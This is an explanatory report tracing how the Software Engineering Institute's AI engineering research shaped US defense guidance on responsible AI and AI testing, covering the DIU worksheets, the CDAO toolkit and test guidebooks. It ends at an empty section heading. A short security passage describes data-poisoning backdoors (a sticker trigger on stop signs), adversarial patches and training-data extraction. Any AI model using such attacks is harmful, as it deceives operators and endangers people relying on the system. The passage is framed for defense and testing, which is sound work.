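# How the Software Engineering Institute's AI engineering work influenced AI assurance in the US Department of Defense

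## What did the SEI propose, and who in government could take it up?

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research center in Pittsburgh that Carnegie Mellon University runs and the US Department of Defense funds. The Department founded it in 1984 to bring engineering discipline to software. Since 2020 the SEI has led a national initiative to do the same for artificial intelligence. It calls this field AI engineering, by which it means building AI systems that are human-centered, scalable, and robust and secure.

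The Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, addressed the same problem through policy. In February 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for military AI. The first requires people to be responsible, which means they must exercise judgment and answer for what the systems do. The other four require systems to be equitable (staff take deliberate steps against unintended bias), traceable (staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design), reliable (each system has well-defined uses, and testers check it within those uses) and governable (people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off). The Department calls applying these principles "Responsible AI".

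AI assurance means producing evidence and arguments that justify confidence that a system meets its requirements and behaves acceptably. Much of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, in which testers measure a system's performance and limits, then judge what the results mean for a decision to buy or field it. The SEI made proposals about both assurance and testing, but it had no power to impose them.

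### An adviser without rule-making power

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center. A university, nonprofit or company runs such a center under a long-term agreement with a government sponsor, to do research that government staff and ordinary contractors cannot do as well. Federal acquisition rules let the center see more government data and plans than an ordinary contractor can. In exchange, it must stay independent and may not compete with companies for federal work.

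The SEI's sponsor is the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, Tom Longstaff, the SEI's chief technology officer, said in *Research Review 2021* (2021). Other agencies can also pay for particular projects. In June 2025 the Department renewed Carnegie Mellon University's contract to operate the SEI for another five years, according to the university's *Renewed Mission*. Five years is the longest term federal rules allow, so the renewal shows that the Department still wanted the institution, though not how it judged the AI work in particular.

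Federal rules reserve policy decisions for government officials, and SEI publications carry a notice that their contents are not official government positions. An SEI recommendation is therefore not binding until an official writes it into an instruction, a regulation or a contract. For example, Carnegie Mellon University credits the SEI with co-creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for checking the cybersecurity of defense suppliers. Suppliers have to comply with it because the Department put it into its regulations.

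The Department also has many other advisers. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf et al., 2020) reported on a study that the Department's central AI office commissioned from a federally funded center at RAND. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) recommended practices to the same national security agencies that the SEI was addressing. An idea that appears first in an SEI paper and later in Department guidance could have come from any of these advisers.

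### How the initiative began

The SEI was using the phrase "AI engineering" before it had a national initiative on the subject. In 2019 Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya recommended eleven practices to decision makers in *AI Engineering*, a short pamphlet that the Department funded through the SEI's contract. They advised teams to check first that a simpler tool wouldn't solve the problem, and to expect to underestimate the resources they need "nine out of ten times." The same year the SEI held a workshop on AI engineering for defense and national security, from which it later derived its three pillars.

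Outside bodies were asking for something similar. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts whose report was the basis for the five ethical principles, recommended an effort to "cultivate and grow the field of AI engineering." Then in July 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created two years earlier, addressed testing in its *Second Quarter Recommendations*. The Department had traditionally tested systems in the last stages of development. The commission argued that this would not work for AI, because its behavior is hard to guarantee in unfamiliar settings and its models keep changing.

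They recommended a Department-wide AI testing framework with eight elements. It should give program staff a way to write requirements that testers can check, and provide methods and metrics for testing them, covering robustness, resistance to attack and the ethical principles. It should also say when a new use or environment requires a fresh evaluation, include operators' real workflow in the tests, and set quality standards for training and test data. The other three elements are modular designs with standard points where testers can connect their tools, a continuous cycle of development and testing, and enough flexibility to cover different missions.

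At the end of that recommendation, the commissioners mentioned the National AI Engineering Initiative, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had recently launched with the SEI and a University of Maryland laboratory, as "an existing effort that would benefit this work." This was a small endorsement from outside the SEI. The commissioners wanted the Secretary of Defense to appoint a lead entity to complete the framework within six months, and they did not propose that the SEI write it.

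The Software Engineering Institute (2020) publicly announced the initiative that October. It said it would lead the work with "funding and guidance" from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. It promised a multi-year research roadmap, along with tools, practices and methods, and quoted the commission's remark as support. Although the Department of Defense funds the institute, the intelligence director's office is separate from the Department, so its funding for the initiative is evidence of demand from the intelligence agencies and only indirectly from the Department.

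At the end of June 2021 the SEI published three white papers, one for each pillar. A day later it announced a new AI Division under Matthew Gaston, who had run the SEI's Emerging Technology Center. Paul Nielsen, the SEI's director, compared the division's creation to the founding of the institute. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021), he said the goal was to turn AI systems from custom-crafted, one-time solutions into repeatable and reliable ones.

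"These papers state the open questions we see in the field," said Rachel Dzombak, who led the SEI's work on AI engineering (Edwards, 2021). The white papers did not provide a ready-made standard. Over a year later, in a webcast, the Software Engineering Institute (2022) still described the pillars as the beginning of an effort to formalize the field.

### The three pillars

The case for a separate discipline is that engineers can't predict a machine learning model's behavior by reading its code, because the model learns that behavior from data. Traditional programs follow explicit instructions, so an engineer can examine each part and predict what it will do. Dzombak (2021) concluded in *AI Engineering* that ordinary software engineering remains necessary but leaves gaps. The SEI sorted these gaps into three pillars, each with three focus areas. The focus areas are broad, and most of the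 concrete practices come from the SEI's related pamphlets, talks and research projects.

Under the human-centered pillar, designers have to understand the context in which people will use a system and notice when that context changes. They also have to plan how people and machines divide the work, and give people the means to oversee it critically. Carnegie Mellon University's *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (2022) turns the requirement about context into questions for a design team, such as how the operator and the system will each detect that conditions have changed, and how both will keep track of the operation's goals. The SEI also offered a checklist for teams to use alongside their organization's ethical principles. The 2019 pamphlet had already recommended that teams collect users' feedback on the output and guard against automation bias, people's tendency to accept a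 machine's answers.

Scalable AI covers the management of data and models, the spread of AI development across a large organization, and algorithms and infrastructure that fit the available hardware. A slide in *The Beginnings of AI Engineering* (Gaston, 2021) illustrated the hardware problem by pairing a chart of the computing power behind the largest models, then doubling every 3.4 months, with the Black Hornet Nano, a reconnaissance drone that fits in a soldier's hand. Horneman and colleagues told teams to record which model version and data produced a given output, so that someone can later reconstruct and justify a decision. They also advised building components that a team can replace without disturbing the rest of the system.

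The robust and secure pillar matters most for assurance because it includes testing. As Gaston put it, a system should "operate reliably when faced with uncertainty or threat." The pillar's focus areas are the robustness of components and whole systems, design against security problems specific to AI, and testing, evaluation and analysis.

The SEI's main complaint about testing was that developers rely on accuracy. Gaston compared two metrics for image segmentation, using the example of a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the model labels correctly. Intersection over union takes the region the model marked as, say, a pedestrian and the region the pedestrian actually fills, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. If the pedestrian fills one percent of the image, road fills the rest, and the model labels everything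 as road, pixel accuracy is 99 percent but intersection over union for the pedestrian is zero. Gaston also wanted evaluators to weigh accuracy against robustness, computing requirements, the size and power limits of the device, exposure to attack, and how well people can interpret the output.

Models with similarly good test scores can also perform differently under other conditions. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, an SEI white paper (Novak, 2021), describes an experiment in which Google researchers trained fifty versions of an image recognition model. All fifty did well on the ordinary test, but their performance varied greatly under stress tests. Some that could handle pixelated images failed on high-contrast ones. Novak suggests training many models and keeping the one that does best under stress, though he admits this is expensive.

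Uncertainty was another concern. A classifier usually attaches a confidence to each answer, and it is calibrated if those confidences match how often it is right:

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

About 80 percent of the answers a model gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. In *Research Review 2021*, Eric Heim, who led an SEI project on the subject, explained why this matters using the example of a robot that maps vehicles. If the model detects a friendly truck with confidence of at least 0.5, the system marks one on the map. Below 0.5, it marks an unknown vehicle or moves the robot to get a better look. If the model is overconfident, the system will mark vehicles as friendly when it should have moved the robot for another look. Heim's team planned to improve models' estimates of when they are likely to be wrong, trace the causes of their uncertainty, and build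 the results into government organizations' models.

Models that pass their tests can still become less accurate afterwards, as conditions change from those in the training data. Grace Lewis led another SEI project on this problem, starting with models that detect objects in satellite images. Developers in industry mostly retrain on a schedule. Retraining too rarely leads people to act on bad output, while retraining too often uses up scarce bandwidth in the field and risks breaking a working system. Lewis proposed metrics to predict when a model's quality would fall below a set threshold, so that developers could time retraining accordingly. Both projects were still research plans in 2021 and far from ready for a test office to include in a manual.

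For security, the SEI grouped attacks by what the attacker makes the model do: learn the wrong thing, do the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing. An attacker who tampers with training data can teach a model to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a certain sticker is on it. An attacker can also fool a finished model without changing its training, for example with a printed patch that hides an aircraft from a detector. Finally, an attacker can query a model to recover private training data, such as a face. For each kind of attack, developers need a defense and testers need a way to verify that it works.

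### What the intelligence sponsorship produced

The white papers were the first visible result of the intelligence director's funding. The clearest later result concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The White House had asked the intelligence director's office to look into uses for them in the intelligence agencies, and as part of that effort the office funded the SEI's Mayflower Project from May to September 2023. Shannon Gallagher and Dzombak discussed the project's findings and recommendations in the SEI podcast *Using Large Language Models in the National Security Realm*. No public document shows an intelligence agency adopting them, though agencies may have done so in classified work.

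Novak's white paper distinguished the confidence a program office gains from testing a system from the confidence of the soldier who has to rely on it in battle. Its sponsor was the acting chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is both an intelligence agency and part of the Department. So here the Department did pay, through one of its own agencies, for SEI advice on how AI changes validation and testing. The public record again documents only the payment.

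### The offices that could act on it

No single office in the Department writes the rules for AI assurance. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the central AI office from 2018 until 2022, when the Department merged it into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO took over its work on responsible AI and AI testing. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys prototypes of commercial technology for the Department, wrote its own responsible AI guidelines with SEI staff.

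The research and engineering office sponsors the SEI, and in 2023 it started the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the SEI coordinates. The office also includes the staff who set guidance for developmental testing, which engineers do while a system is still being built. Operational testing comes later, with ordinary troops under realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees it and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

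In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. In August, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, the Department's main AI office, under the research and engineering office. The CDAO and the SEI's sponsor now report to the same official, which should make it easier for SEI work to reach the CDAO if the CDAO wants it.

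The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's priorities have moved towards speed. In 2026 it lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects," including drone swarms, AI agents for battle management, and a service that gives all Department personnel access to commercial models. Its deputies cover warfighting, intelligence, enterprise systems and policy, and none has testing or responsible AI in their title. This is weak evidence that assurance work has stopped, since a list of leaders doesn't show what staff further down are doing, but it is better evidence of what the leadership wants to be known for. In AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*, Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, similarly described a push beyond pilots and limited experiments towards AI for many more users, including the intelligence agencies.

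### Five signs of influence

With so many offices and advisers working on the same problem, similar wording proves little. Kimberly Sablon of the research and engineering office gave a talk in 2025 under the title *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*. That is very nearly two of the SEI's three pillars, from an official in the office that sponsors the SEI. She may well have had them in mind. But engineers everywhere want systems to be secure, robust and scalable, and the title alone can't settle where she got the words. Five kinds of evidence are worth more:

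1. The Department paid for SEI work. Since it funds the whole institute, this is common, and shows interest more than uptake.
2. Department staff co-wrote a document with SEI staff. Here SEI people had a hand in the text itself, though nobody need have followed it.
3. The Department cited SEI work in its own guidance. A citation shows that officials knew the work, and sometimes which idea they took from it.
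4. The Department required it, through a policy, regulation or contract that obliges somebody to follow an SEI practice.
5. A program used it: people building or testing a particular system applied an SEI method or tool, and there is some record of what they did with it.

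## How did SEI work enter the Department's responsible AI guidance?

The best-documented route was through the DIU. In February 2020 its staff had five new ethical principles to apply but no instructions for doing so. Jared Dunnmon, the technical director of its AI portfolio, told Federal News Network that there was "a wide gap" between stating the principles and turning them into concrete actions on a given program. The DIU began working to close that gap in March 2020.

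The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) released its Responsible AI Guidelines for its own programs on November 15, 2021. Its staff had spent 18 months working with SEI researchers and testing the results, according to Vergun in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*. They also consulted companies, academics and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC).

Accounts differ on how large a part the SEI played. C4ISRNET, a defense trade outlet, reported that the DIU spent 15 months consulting experts, including SEI researchers. Dunnmon and the SEI's Carol Smith described closer involvement in a statement for Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines*, writing that DIU staff drafted the guidelines "in collaboration with" SEI researchers. Because Dunnmon co-wrote the statement, the claim doesn't come only from the SEI.

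The SEI researchers were Smith, who studies how people and machines interact, and Alexandrea Van Deusen, a design researcher. Both discussed their work on the guidelines in an SEI podcast (Software Engineering Institute, 2022). Neither specializes in testing, so the SEI's contribution probably came mostly from its human-centered pillar.

### What the worksheets cover

The guidelines divide a project into planning, development and deployment, and each phase has a visual workflow and a worksheet. As Lisbeth Perez explained in the trade publication MeriTalk, planning covers designing a system to solve a particular problem. During development, the team repeatedly writes and evaluates the code. Deployment begins when officials and contractors start using the system.

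At each phase, the vendor, the DIU's program manager and the military customer work through questions about the system, including who will use it, whom it could harm and how to avoid that harm. The planning worksheet includes a risk assessment, which gives everyone on the project a shared understanding of what could go wrong. Questions about possible harms and plans for handling errors may need longer answers than a question about which metrics to use.

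One of the DIU's two published case studies was a project on "Countering Foreign Malign Influence" with the software company Quantifind. The system searches public and commercially available data for international criminals and their networks, including people who hide their identities. It then builds a knowledge graph, a map of relationships between people and organizations that analysts would struggle to find by hand. A wrong link could draw an innocent person into an investigation.

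During planning, the company and government staff used the questions to discuss their processes, standards and known problems. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's “Ethical Principles for AI”* also describes two technical lessons. Larger language models performed better but could introduce biases and irregular performance, so the team had to weigh the gain against the risk. The team also learned to keep measuring both the individual models and the whole system, because measuring only the models could miss errors that arise when one model works from another's output.

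This is the vendor's own account, and Quantifind also wrote that the guidelines mirrored many principles it already practiced, so it's hard to know what the worksheets changed. They may mainly have given the government a better view of work the company would have done anyway.

### A year of use

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wrote its responsible AI guidelines for its own programs. According to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, a contract may oblige a company to comply with them, and the DIU usually shows compliance by accepting the company's completed worksheet. No statute defines compliance. The Department therefore required a document that SEI staff had helped to develop, but only of some DIU vendors. IAPP's *Department of Defense issues responsible AI guidelines*, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, was too broad in describing the guidelines as compulsory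 for outside developers building military AI.

Eleven vendors piloted the guidelines in 2022, and the DIU reported several problems. It estimated that each worksheet took two to six hours, varying widely with the project's risk. Several vendors at first gave such short answers that DIU staff couldn't judge whether the program complied. Another vendor didn't want to explain how it checked for unintended bias, for fear of revealing commercially sensitive details of its algorithm. It was satisfied after the DIU promised confidentiality and explained that it wanted a description of the metrics, not the source code.

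Reviewing the answers also took more people than the DIU had hoped. Each project had a program manager and a technical expert, with support from a separate team of technical and ethics specialists. An office without such people could hand out the same worksheets but would have no way to judge the answers.

The most serious weakness was in monitoring after deployment. The Department often lacked the staff or tools to monitor a vendor's system, so it depended on the vendor to do it. Military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring. As far as the DIU knew, nobody in the Department had yet audited a deployed AI system. Grace Lewis's project at the SEI addressed this problem, but a worksheet can't ensure that anyone funds the measurements needed to detect a model's decline.

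The DIU observed that companies with a solid grasp of responsible AI also tended to perform better overall, and it suggested using a bidder's responsible AI plan as an indicator of general technical competence. That seems plausible, but the pattern comes from eleven vendors and the DIU published no figures, so it is a weak basis for choosing contractors. The pattern also doesn't show that the worksheets improved anyone's performance.

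Under the DIU's definition, a vendor could successfully complete the process without resolving the issues it found, as long as it had raised and documented them. That makes sense for a process meant to encourage companies to admit problems, but AI assurance also requires somebody to test how serious each documented risk is and decide whether to accept it.

VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) repeated MIT Technology Review's criticism that the DIU's guidelines contain nothing about the use of autonomous weapons, which some ethicists, researchers and regulators oppose. Bryce Goodman, who co-wrote the guidelines for the DIU, replied that they can't offer a universally reliable fix for biased data or a badly chosen algorithm, and that they might not apply to proposed systems that have no route to responsible deployment.

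In reply, Goodman concedes much of the criticism. The worksheets can help a team build a system more carefully, and they might reveal a reason to stop. But they don't establish which weapons the Department should refuse to build, and a design process for commercial prototypes was always unlikely to do so.

### From the DIU's guidelines to the CDAO's toolkit

The Department-wide plan followed in June 2022, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It sets out 64 lines of effort under six headings: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the responsible AI ecosystem, and the workforce. The CDAO coordinates these efforts.

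According to Smith's (2022) slide deck, *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, the SEI's AI Division was supporting the CDAO with "multiple workplans." This suggests that the CDAO wanted the SEI's help in carrying out the strategy, but doesn't show whether the SEI helped write it. The strategy's content doesn't settle this either. For example, its call for AI requirements that staff can test and reuse fits the SEI's thinking, but the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended testable requirements two years earlier.

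The CDAO released the strategy's main product, the Responsible AI Toolkit, on November 14, 2023. The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists the DIU's guidelines and worksheets first among the sources the toolkit built on. The other two are the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and IEEE 7000, an engineering association's standard process for addressing ethical concerns during design.

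The CDAO didn't name the SEI in that list. The SEI therefore influenced the toolkit indirectly, through the DIU's guidelines, which it had helped develop and which the CDAO combined with at least two other frameworks. Because the CDAO credited the guidelines as a whole, the credit doesn't show which of the SEI's ideas are in the toolkit.

At the center of the toolkit is the SHIELD assessment, whose name comes from the initials of its six steps. Take a team building a system that detects and tracks vehicles in drone footage:

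1. **Set Foundations.** The team identifies the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply, along with possible harms and benefits. It records the main issues as short "statements of concern." One might be that the system will misidentify vehicles in weather missing from its training data.
2. **Hone Operationalizations.** The team turns each concern into something it can assess. For the principle that systems must be governable, the CDAO suggests tools that estimate a model's uncertainty or flag inputs unlike its training data.
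3. **Improve & Innovate.** The team tries to reduce the problem, perhaps by collecting more footage in bad weather.
4. **Evaluate Progress.** It measures whether the changes improved on the baseline.
5. **Log for Traceability.** It checks its documentation and shares the lessons with other projects.
6. **Detect via Continuous Monitoring.** After deployment, it watches for declining performance.

The team should address questions labeled "gate" before moving to the next stage. Each project can set its own thresholds for passing a gate, since its staff know what performance the mission needs. The toolkit also lists more than 70 tools, most of them open-source products that the CDAO included as examples without endorsing. The suggestion about uncertainty resembles Eric Heim's project at the SEI, but many other researchers work on the same techniques.

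The toolkit is voluntary. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* states that the toolkit does not "possess any legal or policy authority." The guide also cites a binding rule, Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons. The updated directive requires projects to show that they have plans to stay consistent with the ethical principles and the 2022 strategy. The CDAO suggested that teams could use the toolkit to show this.

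This partly addresses the subject that critics found missing from the DIU's guidelines. In its slides *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, CDAO proposed using the directive as a "pathfinder" for similar requirements in other policies. But the directive requires consistency with the principles and the strategy, which a weapons program could demonstrate without using the toolkit.

### The SEI's templates for assessing harm

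The CDAO also gave the SEI a separate task. The Software Engineering Institute's *Impact Assessment / Harms Analysis Templates* (2023) contains the slides from the kickoff on August 23, 2023, less than three months before the toolkit's release. An impact assessment covers a system's benefits and risks for its users, the people it affects, the Department and wider society. A harms analysis focuses on harms such as discrimination, financial loss, loss of privacy or physical injury.

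Smith led the task with Katie Robinson, a design researcher. Smith had already studied how to make hazard analysis usable for AI developers. Her 2022 slides list that study under AI engineering research for the intelligence director's office, so intelligence funding seems to have paid for some of the groundwork for the Department's task.

The SEI planned the work in three stages. From September to December 2023, its researchers would study uses of AI across the Department, map their risks and choose which uses to focus on. Between October 2023 and March 2024, they would create prototype templates, tools and processes for those uses. They would then try these out with development teams, deliver improved versions by June 2024, and provide vetted versions with guidance between July and October. The CDAO would be responsible for putting them into practice.

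The team had many existing methods to draw on, including Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, Microsoft's harms modeling and a card game called "What Could Go Wrong?" It was less certain about the customer, and "Who will use the templates and how?" was still a discussion question at the kickoff.

The plan also excluded "very high risk implementations of AI." The SEI didn't define the phrase in its slides, but it presumably covers many weapons. If so, the templates would have been most useful for systems such as personnel or maintenance software, and of little use in the cases that worry critics most.

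The first templates were due between October and December 2023, so they could have had little effect on a toolkit that appeared in mid-November. The CDAO's executive summary lists "harms and impact analysis templates" among the items it planned to add later. That item closely matches the SEI's task, which suggests that the office intended to use the results.

There is no public sign that the SEI's work entered the Department's responsible AI guidance. The *Impact and Harm Assessment*, an appendix to the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, contains questions on privacy, fairness and sustainability, all of which were on the SEI's list of harms. But it also covers deterrence, which the SEI didn't list, and supply chain security, although the SEI had excluded hardware and cybersecurity from its harms analysis. The CDAO didn't credit the SEI in the assessment. It also didn't name an SEI template in the section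 on identifying risks in the toolkit's web version, as of September 2025. The CDAO keeps another version for more sensitive government networks, and it could have added the templates there or used them internally.

The SEI helped present the toolkit to companies. On November 30, 2023, its staff held a session for contractors that wanted to work with the CDAO. Participants imagined bidding to build one of four systems, according to the slides in the SEI's *Responsible AI* (2023). The first three would screen job candidates, identify risk factors for health insurers, and answer questions about veterans' benefits. The fourth would recognize hostile forces in active war zones, which is much closer to the very high-risk uses that the SEI had excluded from its template task.

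Each group spent 15 minutes discussing the societal, political, economic or sustainability issues that its system might raise, then worked through the SHIELD section for vendors. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, that section's questions include who is accountable if a purchased system goes wrong, and whether the vendor has budgeted for monitoring, retraining and user training. The budget question addresses a problem from the DIU's pilots, where customers had rarely set aside money for monitoring.

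Afterwards the SEI asked participants what would stop them from using the site, and recruited volunteers for interviews about building AI systems. Its slides also quoted its 2021 white paper on human-centered AI next to the Department's ethical principles. So the pillar did reach prospective contractors directly, though SEI staff had put it in the slides.

### Where responsible AI policy stands in 2026

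Hegseth changed the Department's priorities on January 9, 2026, with an AI strategy, one of three memoranda described in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy does not mention ethical AI use. The strategy's section on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and rejects models with ideological "tuning."

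In orders quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth then told the CDAO to make benchmarks for "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI and to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his directives. He also wanted contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use," so that vendors' usage policies would not restrict lawful military applications. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Department's contracting policy director issued procurement guidance in October on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." Those ideas reached acquisition leaders through an official memo within a year, whereas the CDAO had left the toolkit voluntary.

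Hegseth did not abolish the earlier work. In February 2026 the CDAO still offered the toolkit for self-evaluation and had updated its text to refer to the "DoW AI Ethical Principles." But it still called the toolkit a minimum viable product, as it had called the first version in 2023.

The office behind it had filled only three of its ten authorized positions that month, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). At the time, the Department reported 378 uses of AI.

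Both figures come from an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, still treats responsible AI as the Department's approach and the CDAO as the office in charge of overseeing it. GAO recommended that the CDAO address its staffing needs and define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum where Department staff resolve responsible AI issues. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects don't always closely follow the Department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

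## Did SEI testing methods reach the Department's test guidance?

Teams can use the DIU's worksheets and the CDAO's toolkit to check whether they have tested a system properly. For guidance on how to test a system during development, testers can turn to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. The developmental test office, which is part of the SEI's sponsor, published it in February 2025.

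Much of the advice in the guidance resembles what SEI researchers had recommended three years earlier. But the only SEI paper in its reference list dates from 1998 and is about control software.

### Six questions for a test plan

Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy*, set out the SEI's case on testing, with Department funding. They started from the SEI's complaint that developers rely too much on accuracy. They added that many teams treat testing as a single stage, and that the people at each stage hardly talk to one another. Since nobody can test every possible input, they wanted teams to choose their tests deliberately, and they offered six questions to help:

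1. What does the team want to learn? An image classifier usually returns only its most confident answer, but testers should look at the others too. If it hesitates between two similar trucks, a person might as well. If it mixes up a truck and a building, the model probably has a more serious fault.
2. What practical obstacles will testers meet? Ordinary software developers can look for bugs. It takes specialists to judge how well people and machines work together, or to recognize that a new class of object has appeared. Testers who can't find out where the training data came from will struggle to detect bias or choose unusual cases to try.
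3. What are the biggest risks? Existing methods can estimate how much damage a failure would do. How to estimate the likelihood of an AI failure is still an open problem, so teams may have to rely on experts' judgment.
4. What do the metrics mean? Facebook used the time people spent on its platform as a stand-in for social connection, and its algorithm learned to show them posts that upset or angered them.
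5. How will the system cope with scale and complexity? Testers need to know what a wrong answer does to the components that depend on it, and how conditions in the field differ from those in the laboratory.
6. Does the system show bias or other unintended behavior? The news organization ProPublica examined a model for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Its accuracy was similar across racial groups, but it wrongly labeled Black defendants as reoffenders twice as often as white defendants.

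Teams should return to these questions as circumstances change. Turri and colleagues imagine a streaming service for old songs, whose developers test its speech recognition on middle-aged and older users. Six months later, teenagers start to join and accuracy falls. The original test was sound, but it no longer covers everyone using the service.

The questions are a good way to plan tests, but they don't include thresholds or procedures, so a test office would still need someone to write the test method. The SEI researchers themselves called for more research on several of the questions.

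### Setting measurable conditions

The SEI worked with the Army's AI Integration Center to build Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE), which is closer to a working procedure. A team using MLTE first agrees on the qualities a system needs and sets a measurable condition for each. The team then collects evidence and reports which conditions the system has met.

Turri and colleagues show why the agreement has to come first with the example of a system that finds vehicles in overhead images. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms could overwhelm people who have to make quick decisions. During longer surveillance, people have more time to check alerts, and a missed vehicle could be more serious.

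Suppose that testers run such a detector on 10,000 small images, 200 of which contain one vehicle each. They use two metrics:

precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

recall = vehicles found ÷ vehicles present

The reconnaissance team requires precision of at least 80 percent, and the surveillance team requires recall of at least 95 percent. The detector raises 200 alerts, of which 170 are correct, so it passes for reconnaissance and fails for surveillance. After the developers make it more sensitive, it finds 192 vehicles but raises 400 false alarms, so it now fails for reconnaissance and passes for surveillance.

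| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 99.4% | 85% | 85% |
| More sensitive version | 95.9% | 32% | 96% |
| One that never raises an alert | 98.0% | undefined | 0% |

A detector that does nothing scores higher on accuracy than the only version the surveillance team could accept. A report that lists the result for each condition would keep the team from preferring the detector that does nothing, as long as the team chose the right conditions.

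The evidence of influence is stronger for MLTE than for the 2022 paper because Army staff helped build the tool, but joint development alone doesn't show that an Army program used it.

### What the Department tells its testers

In four test frameworks, the CDAO reached similar conclusions about accuracy. It announced the frameworks in May 2024 as a first step towards more detailed guidebooks (CDAO, 2024). The frameworks cover the AI model, the people who use it, its integration with other systems, and its performance in realistic operations.

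According to the Department of Defense's summary of the frameworks, correctness is an intuitive measure of a model, but testers should also examine bias, explainability, robustness and resilience. That is close to the SEI's argument. The framework on users covers 13 concepts, including workload and whether troops trust a system as much as its performance deserves. The CDAO found no ready-made measurements for two of the 13: how well a system explains its reasoning, and emergence, the unexpected behavior that can arise when people and systems interact.

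The CDAO named no outside contributors in its announcement. That says little about who helped, since press offices often leave such credits out.

The developmental test office's guidebook summarizes the frameworks and adds much more detail. It divides the work into four steps, in which testers evaluate the data, then the model, then the complete system, and keep tracking performance after troops start using the system.

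The main difficulty is generalizing from the tests. Engineers can test an aircraft at selected speeds and altitudes and estimate how it will behave in between, because its behavior mostly changes smoothly. They can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. Machine learning models can change their output sharply after a tiny change in the input, and no theory predicts where this will happen. Testers who rely on the usual statistical designs will therefore tend to overestimate how predictable a system is.

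The test office's approach is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst case, testers search for failures between the planned test points and use each result to choose the next input. They can sometimes also use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a model will not produce certain dangerous outputs. One tool did this for a network of 10,000 neurons, which is much smaller than a large language model.

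Much of this agrees with Turri and colleagues, who had also written that exhaustive testing was impossible. The test office's example of misleading accuracy is a model that never predicts a terrorist attack. In another, a contractor rewarded for detecting chemical attacks penalizes missed attacks so heavily in training that the detector may raise too many false alarms for troops to use it. The SEI's reconnaissance example rests on the same reasoning, that developers can't choose the right balance of errors until they know the mission.

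But the guidebook lacks one of the SEI's more distinctive recommendations. Turri and colleagues wanted testers to check that a model's confidence scores are calibrated before users see them. Eric Heim, who led the SEI's project on this problem, co-wrote the paper. The guidebook's section on metrics covers accuracy, precision, recall and several ways of combining them, but not the calibration of confidence scores. When the guidebook discusses calibration, it means calibrating operators' trust in the system. If the test office had worked from the SEI's paper, the check on confidence scores would have been an obvious one to keep.

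The two documents also differ on access to training data. Turri and colleagues warned that testers might not get it, and suggested changing team structures or documentation. The test office treated this as a contracting problem, because standard contract language about "data" may not cover the data used to train a model. It advised testers to explain early on what access is worth to the program, for example by estimating how much extra testing the government would have to pay for without it. This advice is more useful to a program office, and it reflects knowledge of defense contracts that the SEI paper doesn't contain.

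The guidebook treats bias unevenly. Testers should look for unwanted bias in the data and can find tools for this in the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit. But the test office lists only four of the Department's five ethical principles, omitting "equitable." It then explains how testing for the first supports the "other four," although the list has only three others, so someone probably removed one late in drafting.

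The reference to the toolkit creates an indirect link to the SEI through the DIU's guidelines, but the link is weak because the test office recommends the toolkit for its bias tools.

### Where the ideas could have come from

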